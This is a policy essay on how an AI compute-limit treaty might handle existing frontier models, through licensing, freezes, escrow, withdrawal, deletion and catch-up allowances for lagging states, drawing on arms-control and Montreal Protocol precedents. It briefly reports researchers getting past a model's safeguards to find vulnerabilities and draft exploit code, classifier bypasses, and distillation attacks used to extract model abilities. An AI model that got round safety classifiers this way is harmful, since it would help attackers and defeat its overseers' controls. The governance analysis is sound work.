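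If a model fails its test, its owner gets a period to fix it and apply again. The repair may involve retraining, so the treaty would have to permit some training to make models safer. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish this from training that makes models more capable. A low cap on compute would help, since teaching a model to refuse certain requests takes far less of it than adding new abilities. If the model fails again, the agency suspends the licence and the state must withdraw the model.

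The treaty also needs a rule for models still in the queue when the two years run out. If these models stay in service by default, their owners gain by delaying the tests. If they must stop, a rival government with inspectors at the agency can shut a model down by stalling its tests. A fair rule would extend permission only for owners who applied on time and gave the inspectors everything they asked for.

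Besides being safer than exemption, licensing weakens the incentive to rush. Under a plain exemption, a company that finishes a huge model the day before the cutoff can keep it regardless of its capabilities. If the model would later need a licence, the company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it and then have to withdraw it. Some incentive would remain, since a company whose model passed would have one that nobody else may build. The EU avoids this inequality by letting newcomers release new models under the same rules. A treaty could come close to this by adopting Miotti's or Aguirre's plan, either of which would license some new models too.

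### Objections to a late licence

The licence would govern what owners do with their models from now on, and nobody would be punished for having trained one. This answers the objection owners would raise, that the rules are retroactive because no licence existed when they trained their models. Giving owners time to comply would also ease the burden. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes Article 111(3) as grandfathering and calls it sensible, because providers need significant time and effort to comply.

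A long grace period is politically risky, however, because it gives owners years to lobby for more time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has already postponed its high-risk rules. The same amendment left the deadline for older general-purpose models unchanged, so delay is not inevitable. A treaty deadline might be harder to move, since all the parties would have to agree, but one powerful state could ignore it.

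Another objection is that owners cannot supply information they no longer have. This is a serious problem for a copyright law, which depends on what a company did with other people's work. A safety licence depends mostly on what the model can do now, and evaluators can test that without knowing where the data came from. The important records are those showing how much compute the training run used and when it took place. Without them, nobody can be sure that a model exceeds the training limit or that it predates the treaty.

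When a model's compute records are gone, a treaty could presume that the model exceeded the limit if its abilities match those of models known to have exceeded it. The owner would then have to prove that it didn't. This would sometimes be unfair, because test scores give only a rough estimate of compute. But if the presumption were wrong, the owner would have to put the model through a test that it might well pass, which seems a reasonable burden.

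Open-weight models are a harder case. The EU excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission says this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to meet all its duties for a model that thousands of people may already have copied. Meta can test and document the model, but if the model failed an international test, Meta could only stop distributing it.

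A treaty could make the companies that run open models responsible instead. If the treaty included monitored facilities like those in the MIRI draft, it could require each operator to hold a licence for every model it runs there. That would cover cloud companies that serve open models to large numbers of customers, but not people with a few chips of their own. Testing the models those people can download would still be worthwhile, because if evaluators found that one could exploit a certain kind of software flaw, governments would have a reason to get that flaw fixed quickly.

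The licence would therefore be strict for closed models and loose for open ones, even if they were equally dangerous. A developer that expected a treaty might publish its weights before the cutoff to escape the tests. To discourage this, states could make developers liable for models they release after the treaty is announced, but that would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

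The most serious doubt is whether an agency would dare to refuse a licence to a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Businesses would have built products on it, and the owner's government would defend it. Publishing the pass mark before the first test would make it harder to lower the standard for one company afterwards. A licence that expired unless renewed would also help, since officials would not have to take the unpopular step of switching the model off.

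Both devices still depend on governments being willing to enforce the result. Partial remedies are more promising, because an agency that can restrict a model's dangerous functions will less often have to choose between approving the model and removing it. These remedies would not be enough for a model whose weights alone were a threat.

At least one regulator has acted against a very popular AI service. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The company restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. This suggests that a regulator can enforce its conditions if the owner can meet them easily. But ChatGPT was a foreign company's product, so Italy wasn't putting a leading company of its own at risk. Under a treaty, refusing a license would be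 hardest for the United States and China, which would have to withdraw their own companies' best models.

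## The case for freezing, withdrawing or deleting existing models

Some people would withdraw the leading companies' best models despite the losses this would cause. Anyone who believes that models above the training limit are too dangerous to build has a reason to agree. A model finished the day before the cutoff can do as much harm as an identical one finished the day after. A treaty that bans only the later model would keep the danger from growing but would not reduce it.

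Drafters ban large training runs partly because nobody knows beforehand what a run will produce. This weakens the case for restricting existing models, which their owners can test. If millions of people have used a model for years without disaster, that is some evidence that it is safe to run. A government could therefore reasonably ban new runs above 10^25 FLOP and still exempt GPT-4. An exemption for GPT-6 Astra would be harder to defend, because its hacking abilities alarmed its own developer.

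### Who wants existing models gone

Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty is still the strictest text. It would require states to prohibit even possession of a model above the threshold. Other advocates of a halt mostly talk about development. For example, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but her post, as VOA quoted it, did not mention models already in use.

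Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that could affect finished models. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Scripps News reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that companies that broke the law could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction.

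Casar has said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that his bill also bans systems with what he calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying their own functions. Some existing models may already have one of these characteristics. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which suggests that the best models are close to having one. If a regulator applied the ban to existing models, it would presumably start by requiring the capability to be removed and reserve destruction for superintelligence itself.

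Which existing models are affected therefore depends on the definition of superintelligence. The one-page summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The summary's wording might cover models already on sale, while the press release's wording would probably exclude most of them.

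The bill's pause is a separate measure that stops development. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the trigger for the pause at 10^25 operations. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump could veto it.

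The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. This would make later withdrawal possible, though the bill itself would not withdraw any models. A developer that has published its weights could not comply.

### Freezing an old model

The mildest restriction is a freeze, which leaves a model in service but forbids its owner to train it further. The model keeps its existing capabilities, and users may still get more out of it with better prompts or tools. A freeze also prevents the owner from training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

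Owners could make some repairs without changing the weights. Anthropic protects Fable 5 partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests. When researchers found a way around them in 2026, the company trained a better classifier and left the main model in place. A freeze that allowed such repairs would reduce safety less than it first appears to.

A freeze also needs a rule about models built from existing ones. If a treaty counted only new computation, an owner could add a little training to an old model, call the result a small new model and stay far below the limit. The MIRI draft addresses this by capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP. One published proposal for compute thresholds goes further and counts all the computation that contributed to a system, including the training of any base model and of any model that may have written some of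 the training data. It also counts the computation behind those models, going back as far as September 2021.

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^26 FLOP but exempts an existing model that was trained with 5×10^26. Its owner wants to fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, using 10^21 FLOP.

| What the owner does | New computation | Total under the causal-history rule |
|---|---|---|
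| Fine-tunes the old model | 10^21 FLOP | 5.00001×10^26 FLOP |
| Trains a small model on the old model's answers | 10^24 FLOP | 5.01×10^26 FLOP |
| Fine-tunes that small model | 10^21 FLOP | Just over 5.01×10^26 FLOP |

All three runs are at least a hundred times below the line if only new computation counts, and all three are five times over it under the causal-history rule. Further training can only add to the total, so nobody could lawfully use the old model as a base for new ones, however small the change. (The second total would be slightly higher in practice, because producing the answers also takes computation.)

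The ban need not be permanent. Under the proposal, the thresholds would rise slightly every day, so descendants of the old model would become lawful once the threshold passed 5×10^26. But a board of experts could vote to lower the thresholds if a discovery made training more efficient. A run above the higher of the two thresholds could go ahead early only if a supermajority of the board and every party consented.

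Read literally, the rule would also stop the owner from running the old model, since each answer is a calculation whose history includes the model's training. The proposal's inspection provisions cover training runs, so this may not be intended, but a treaty would have to specify whether running the model is allowed.

Newcomers would find the rule hardest to follow. Chatbots have written much of the text added to the web since late 2022, and a developer that trains on it may have to count the compute used to train every model that wrote any of it. The leading developers don't publish those figures, so a newcomer could not calculate its total. The proposal offers a safe harbour to anyone who starts training from random weights and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021, but the resulting model would contain no information about anything since. A treaty could ignore stray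 chatbot text and count only deliberate copying, but inspectors would then have to judge why a developer chose its data.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest milder rules for existing laws. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent produces a statistically significant gain of about 2 per cent. For a model trained on the outputs of another, they would allow for training having used up to about ten times less compute, so the small model in the second row would count as at most 10^25 FLOP, well below the line.

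The fine-tuning rule is meant to catch models gradually approaching a reporting threshold. If a treaty used the same 15% to limit changes to an exempt model, the owner of the 5×10^26 model could add 7.5×10^25 FLOP of training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model once fine-tuning reached a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. Either allowance exceeds the training compute of almost every model known in 2025. Of these rules, only the causal-history rule makes a freeze complete, though it is far too broad for ordinary regulation.

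### Limiting how much an old model runs

A government could also restrict inference. It might cap the number of chips that serve a model or the computation used per task, or forbid particular uses such as AI research. This matters for a training limit because developers can partly replace training with inference, by letting a model work longer on a problem or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is efficient usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. By that estimate, the owner of an exempt model trained with 10^25 FLOP could sometimes get results that would otherwise require a model trained with 10^27. They caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this trade-off.

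A cap on how much existing models can be run works best against dangers that depend on scale. Automated AI research would probably need many copies of a model working for weeks, so a company that could run only a few copies would make much less progress. The cap is nearly useless against a user who needs one correct answer, such as the location of a flaw in a bank's software. It would also require the inspections of running models that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid, and it would not reach people running downloaded models on a few chips.

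### Putting the weights in escrow

Under escrow, a custodian trusted by all parties holds the weights, and the owner can use them only on agreed terms. The owner could encrypt the file and split the key among itself, its government and an international agency, so that none of them could open it alone. The custodian would never see the model's design, which should make companies less reluctant to hand over the weights.

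Escrow suits a model that nobody is using. Its owner could not secretly retrain it, and a thief would get only encrypted data. If the treaty collapsed or evaluators cleared the model, the owner could get it back, so a state would risk less by agreeing to escrow than by agreeing to deletion. But a state that left the treaty could also return to the frontier as soon as it recovered the key. The parties would have to decide whether a departing state gets its models back.

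A model still in use is harder to hold in escrow, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to answer a question, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. The custodian would therefore have to run the servers or watch them closely. Escrow also cannot prove that the owner kept no other copies.

### Withdrawing access: Fable 5 in June 2026

Closing access is stricter, because customers lose the model even if its owner keeps the weights. The United States imposed this on one of its own leading companies in 2026.

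Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

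The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow fault. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

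S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told lawmakers the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that listed trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

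Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own.

The case is some evidence that a powerful state would withdraw its own company's best model. The US government did so within hours, under powers it already had. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and its purpose was to protect US security by keeping the model away from foreigners. A treaty would require a lasting withdrawal that also applied to Americans, as part of a bargain with China. The models were also only three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them.

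The suspension cut off customers, but Anthropic kept the weights and could restore the service as soon as the government allowed it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension also removed little of the ability that had worried the government, because other models with that ability stayed available. A treaty would need a standard for when a fault justifies withdrawal. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A regulator might prefer a standard that did not come from a company it regulates.

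### Deletion and the disarmament precedents

If every copy of a model were deleted, nobody could steal or misuse it, and its owner would lose the advantage it gave them over everyone else. But researchers could no longer study it, and the owner would still have the code, data and staff to train a replacement if the limit lapsed. Smaller models that others had trained on its outputs would also survive.

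States have agreed to destroy existing weapons before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to "stockpile or retain" chemical weapons and makes no exception for existing stocks. Members had to declare their stocks within 30 days of joining, and original members had to destroy theirs by April 2007. The first intermediate target was to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous weapons within three years. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants to watch.

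The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed extensions of up to five years, but the United States and Russia, which held most of the world's declared stocks, missed the final deadline of April 2012. The other members let them continue destroying their stocks, with regular reports on progress. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. By then the eight countries that had declared stocks had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes.

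The two largest holders of chemical weapons were late in destroying them, largely because burning or neutralising the agents safely is slow and expensive. A company can erase a file in minutes, so a treaty on AI models would not need to allow extra time for this. But in 1985, more than a decade before the convention took effect, the United States had already decided to destroy its ageing chemical weapons, which its armed forces no longer much wanted. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from their best models every day.

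START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, cut existing stocks without eliminating them. The United States and Russia each had until December 2001 to get down to 1,600 missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each side had to destroy much of the surplus in ways the other could see. American crews cut B-52 bombers into pieces and left them in the open in Arizona for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them. Negotiators limited missiles and bombers because they were large enough to count, and the treaty did not require either side to dismantle the warheads it removed.

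Deleting model weights, like destroying warheads, is hard to verify. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Inspectors could search a company's access logs and watch it erase its servers, but erasure leaves no wreckage to photograph, and no inspection can prove that a second copy does not exist.

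Even chemical weapons, which are far bulkier than model weights, can be hidden. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, all of which had been destroyed by early 2016. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible.

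A treaty could follow the example of START by limiting the machines that run models. A hidden copy would then be hard to use on a large scale, since serving millions of people takes a data centre that inspectors can find, but a small group could still use it. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-weight model and run it on that scale. A hidden copy would also become more valuable as other states deleted theirs, so a state that suspected its rival of keeping one would have more reason to do the same.

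## The case for letting lagging states catch up first

Exempting, licensing or withdrawing existing models would leave the cutoff date unchanged, but states that are behind may object to the date itself. A limit of 10^26 FLOP set in mid-2025, with an exemption for existing models, would have protected two American models and no known Chinese one. Chinese companies might have crossed the line a year later, but the treaty would have stopped them, giving a temporary American lead legal protection for as long as the ban lasted. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967.

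Lagging states' complaint about the exemption depends on the lead being temporary without the limit. A state that would never have built a model above the limit loses very little when others are exempted. The complaint is stronger if the leading states chose the cutoff date, and stronger still if they had been holding the others back, as China says the United States has done by restricting chip sales.

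### Chinese reactions to the September slowdown calls

The closest thing to evidence of how China would react to such a date comes from a September 2026 argument about a proposed slowdown, in which nobody discussed a treaty clause on existing models.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the AI industry to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing further would let the Chinese projects pull ahead. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's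 cooperation.

Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about the essay, the calls to slow down, and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Guo replied that all parties should promote AI that is open, inclusive and of benefit to everyone, according to *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua (吴 and 曹, 2026). He said that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, as *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, in Forbes' Bosnian edition, also noted.

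China's commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run newspaper Global Times came closest to the argument about rank. Forbes summarised its commentary as saying that the plan was to stifle China's development first, widen the gap, and only then offer Beijing conditional talks on slowing down. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quoted the same commentary as accusing Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

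In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down. He expected American companies to keep going while asking others to stop. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, told the newspaper that the slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for international trade in Beijing, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington but also said that the major economies needed to coordinate. Stan reports that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed to a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

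None of these people asked for a later cutoff date or a quota of training runs. Global Times chose whom to interview, so their agreement is better evidence of the official line than of the range of opinion in China. Still, they took Amodei's proposal as a way to lock in a lead, even though he was proposing that his own side slow down. That objection would be much stronger against a treaty that let American companies keep their models and forbade Chinese companies to match them. Newsday (2026) reported that Xi Jinping had already told a conference in Shanghai in July that no single nation should dominate AI.

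American statements gave lagging states some grounds for suspicion. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic wrote that the task for America and its allies was largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees American chip policy as an effort to stay dominant and prevent China from closing the gap. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

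Amodei's limit leaves more room for a bargain than either side acknowledged. If American companies slowed by the full length of their lead, Chinese projects would catch up. A treaty that let China train up to the American level and no further would have the same result. Such a treaty would conflict with Amodei's chip policy, which is meant to preserve the lead, but it would not create the Chinese lead he fears. Bauschard gives Washington a reason to consider it. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to respond, and cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might then act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work.

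Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. If that figure reflects real ability, a catch-up allowance would be a small concession to China and a much larger one to countries such as India, whose developers are further behind.

### Ways to let a state catch up

Drafters could meet the complaint in at least five ways, and only some of them involve more training.

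| Design | What the lagging state receives | New models over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | Its own cutoff, some years after the leaders' | As many as it can finish |
| Quota | A fixed number of runs, up to the size of the largest exempt model | A fixed number |
| Grace for projects under way | Permission to finish what it had contracted for by a set day | Few, known in advance |
| Access | Guaranteed use of the exempt models, or copies of them | None |
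| Revenue share | Part of what owners earn from exempt models | None |

Letting the limit take effect later for the lagging state is the simplest design and the easiest to get wrong. It also needs a ceiling on training compute, or the lagging state could overtake the leaders. Suppose the leaders' largest model took 5×10^26 FLOP when they stopped, and the lagging state's largest took 5×10^25. If the lagging state's runs grew 4.6-fold a year, the pace in Epoch AI's central scenario for the world's largest runs, it would catch up in about a year and a half. After three years without a ceiling, its largest run would reach about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the leaders' largest.

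A ceiling equal to the leaders' compute would still be too high, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match a given model. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of about 5.6×10^25 FLOP two years after the cutoff would match a model that had taken 5×10^26, and a newcomer allowed the full 5×10^26 could build something far stronger than any model the leaders had kept. The ceiling would have to fall each year to produce equality. On these figures, a lagging state with access to the better algorithms could match the leaders' old models with a run barely larger than one it had already done. If the treaty also banned algorithm research, as the MIRI draft would, progress would be slower and the ceiling could stay higher.

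A quota limits the number of runs as well as their size. A government that is allowed two runs must decide which of its companies gets them. The treaty would also have to stop states from selling their quotas to companies from leading states, because such sales would give the leaders extra runs.

Lagging states could get access to exempt models in several ways. The weakest is a promise that foreign customers can buy the service on the same terms as domestic ones. A stronger form would place a copy of the model in a data centre in the lagging state, with inspectors from both sides guarding the weights. The strongest would give the lagging state the weights. A revenue share would instead compensate lagging states with money. If owners paid 5 per cent of their income from exempt models into a common fund, a model earning $10 billion a year would contribute $500 million, which poorer members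 could spend on computing for permitted uses.

### Ten years' grace in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used several of these devices at once. Its original version required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosols, at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

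Article 5 let developing countries delay each of these steps by ten years "to meet [their] basic domestic needs". A country qualified only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, and it could not exceed that amount during the grace period. Americans were using roughly four times as much, so poorer countries could increase their use but not reach the leading countries' level.

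The protocol also gave these countries a later baseline for their eventual cuts. Industrialised countries had to cut from their 1986 consumption, while a developing country could use its average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Without the per-person cap, every developing country would have had a reason to raise its consumption until 1997. An AI treaty that based a lagging state's allowance on its largest model in some future year would create the same incentive and need a similar cap.

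Article 2(6) dealt with factories that were not yet finished. It applied to countries outside the developing group, and negotiators wrote it with the Soviet Union in mind, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. A country could add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 baseline on four conditions:

- The plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the protocol opened for signature.
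- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country completed it by 31 December 1990.
- The extra output did not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The second condition did the most to prevent abuse. Its date had passed before delegates met in Montreal, so nobody could add a factory to the plan to claim the exemption. A treaty on AI could copy the whole clause for training runs. A state could finish a run if its developer had ordered the chips before signature and its government or the company's board had approved the project some months earlier. The run would have to end by a fixed date and stay below a ceiling. This would also settle what to do with half-finished runs in leading states. Eligibility would be harder to prove than it was for a factory, which stands in one place, because a company could pass off approval for a data centre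 as approval for a training run.

The grace period alone did not persuade the largest developing countries to join. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both wanted help to develop without CFCs as well as time to keep using them, which is a point in favour of access and revenue shares.

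During the grace period, China became the world's largest producer of CFCs as industrialised countries closed their plants. Developing countries still phased out CFCs by 2010, partly because substitutes existed and the fund helped pay for them. A state that had spent its grace period building a powerful model would have no comparable substitute unless the treaty let everyone use permitted models of similar quality.

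### Pioneer investors on the seabed

The law of the sea took a different approach, protecting those who had already invested while giving others a little longer to join them. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, made the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and set up an international authority to manage mining there. Companies from a few rich countries had already spent heavily searching for polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore rich in manganese, nickel and copper. Resolution II, adopted alongside the convention, gave these "pioneer investors" exclusive rights to explore an area before the authority existed, and priority for later mining permits.

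To qualify, an investor had to have spent at least $30 million in 1982 dollars, at least a tenth of it on surveying the area it claimed, and its home state had to sign the convention. France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four Western consortia had to spend the money before 1 January 1983. Any other developing state, or a company from one, had until 1 January 1985.

The later date gave poorer states two more years to meet the same standard, with no limit on how many states could use it. India, although a developing country, had spent enough to be listed with the first group, and in 1987 it became the first pioneer to register. China, which qualified as a developing state, registered in 1991.

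Each pioneer applicant also had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The commission in charge chose which half to reserve for the international authority and developing states. Since the applicant didn't know which half it would keep, it had no reason to make one of them worse. Pioneers also had to train staff for the authority and, if asked, explore the reserved half at the authority's expense.

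An AI treaty could use the same kind of division. A company that wanted exemptions might declare its models in pairs of similar ability, and the treaty body would choose one of each pair for lagging states to use. The company would have little to gain by offering a weak model, because it might end up with that one itself. The rule would work only for companies with several strong models, and testers would have to confirm that the two models in each pair were equally capable.

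The United States, which had the most advanced mining companies, voted against the convention in April 1982 and did not sign it, objecting among other things to the rules on transferring technology. None of the four Western consortia registered as a pioneer. The protection Resolution II offered early investors was evidently not enough to make the United States accept the duties towards latecomers. American negotiators might react the same way to a treaty that exempted GPT-6 Astra on condition that India or China could use it.

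The main reason to be careful with the seabed mining precedent is that extra pioneers did the others very little harm. Nobody was mining nodules commercially in 1982 or for decades afterwards, and another claim on a vast seabed endangered no one.

### More models, or access to the old ones

The main objection to any catch-up run is that it adds another dangerous model. As an illustration, if each model over the limit had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, ten models would carry a combined risk of about 9.6 per cent a year, and four more would raise it to about 13 per cent. A newcomer's model might be riskier than the others, because the newcomer would have less practice at testing a powerful model and guarding its weights. Catch-up runs would also keep large training clusters busy in several countries, which would make it easier to hide an illegal run among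 the legal ones.

A leading state would struggle to make this objection while it kept its own models. If a Chinese equivalent of Astra is too dangerous to build, keeping Astra is hard to defend. The leader's best answer is again that evaluators can test an existing model but not a future one. That difference matters, but less for a run that only repeats what others have done than for one at a new scale. The treaty could therefore require the leaders' models to pass a licensing test first, then allow catch-up runs only to a level at which those models had passed. If the models failed, the leaders would have to withdraw them, and lagging states would no longer have a gap to close.

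Defenders of the treaty also reply that a lagging state usually wants what a model can do, which it could get without training one. A Brazilian hospital that uses a model for diagnosis has no reason to care where it was trained. For most commercial and scientific uses, guaranteed access to existing models would give lagging states nearly all the benefit without anyone training a new one. Open-weight models already provide some of this access. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that two free-to-download Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026.

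Access to another country's model is a poor substitute for having one's own when a state fears the supplier. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off within hours. No government would plan its defence around a model on a rival's servers, where the rival could read its questions or refuse to answer them. A treaty could forbid suppliers from cutting off members, but a state in a crisis would not want to rely on that promise.

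Leading states would also worry that access lets others catch up by distillation. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from leading models, according to The Korea Times. A lagging state with guaranteed access could collect a large number of answers and use them to train a smaller model below the treaty's training limit. The supplier could limit how many questions each customer asks and watch for suspicious patterns, but a limit strict enough to prevent distillation would defeat the purpose of access.

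Keeping copies of the weights in the lagging state under joint guard would avoid some of these problems. The supplier could not switch the model off from abroad, and inspectors could check that nobody retrained it. This would also add less danger than a new training run, since testers would already know the model. But a government could expel the inspectors and keep the weights, and it would then have everything a catch-up run would have given it.

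## How much of a leader's advantage an exemption preserves

A lagging state needs less compensation if the leaders' old models soon lose their value. People who would exempt existing models tend to expect this, because developers normally replace a model within months. States that want to catch up before a limit takes effect expect the old models to keep their value, because a treaty would forbid replacing them. Either side could be right, depending on what owners may still do with their models and whether researchers may keep improving algorithms.

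### What the owner keeps

An exempt model earns revenue without further spending on training. In an open market, competitors soon threaten that income by launching similar models at lower prices. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in the summer of 2026 and was much cheaper to use. In tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, an average task cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

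A training ban would stop Moonshot from closing the remaining gap, but its K3 model would be exempt too. American companies would keep the customers who need the best model and face cheap competition for the rest. The customers they keep seem to be worth a lot. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

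Customers also supply data. Their questions and corrections show the owner where the model fails, and records of long programming tasks are good material for training another model. Rivals work hard to get such records. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The owner of an exempt model collects this data through its normal business for as long as the treaty lasts.

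The owner can use the data to distil the old model into a smaller one below the training limit. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The tenfold saving in training compute that Pistillo and Villalobos allow for distillation is a maximum, and the gains are uneven. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes does not improve the student model at all.

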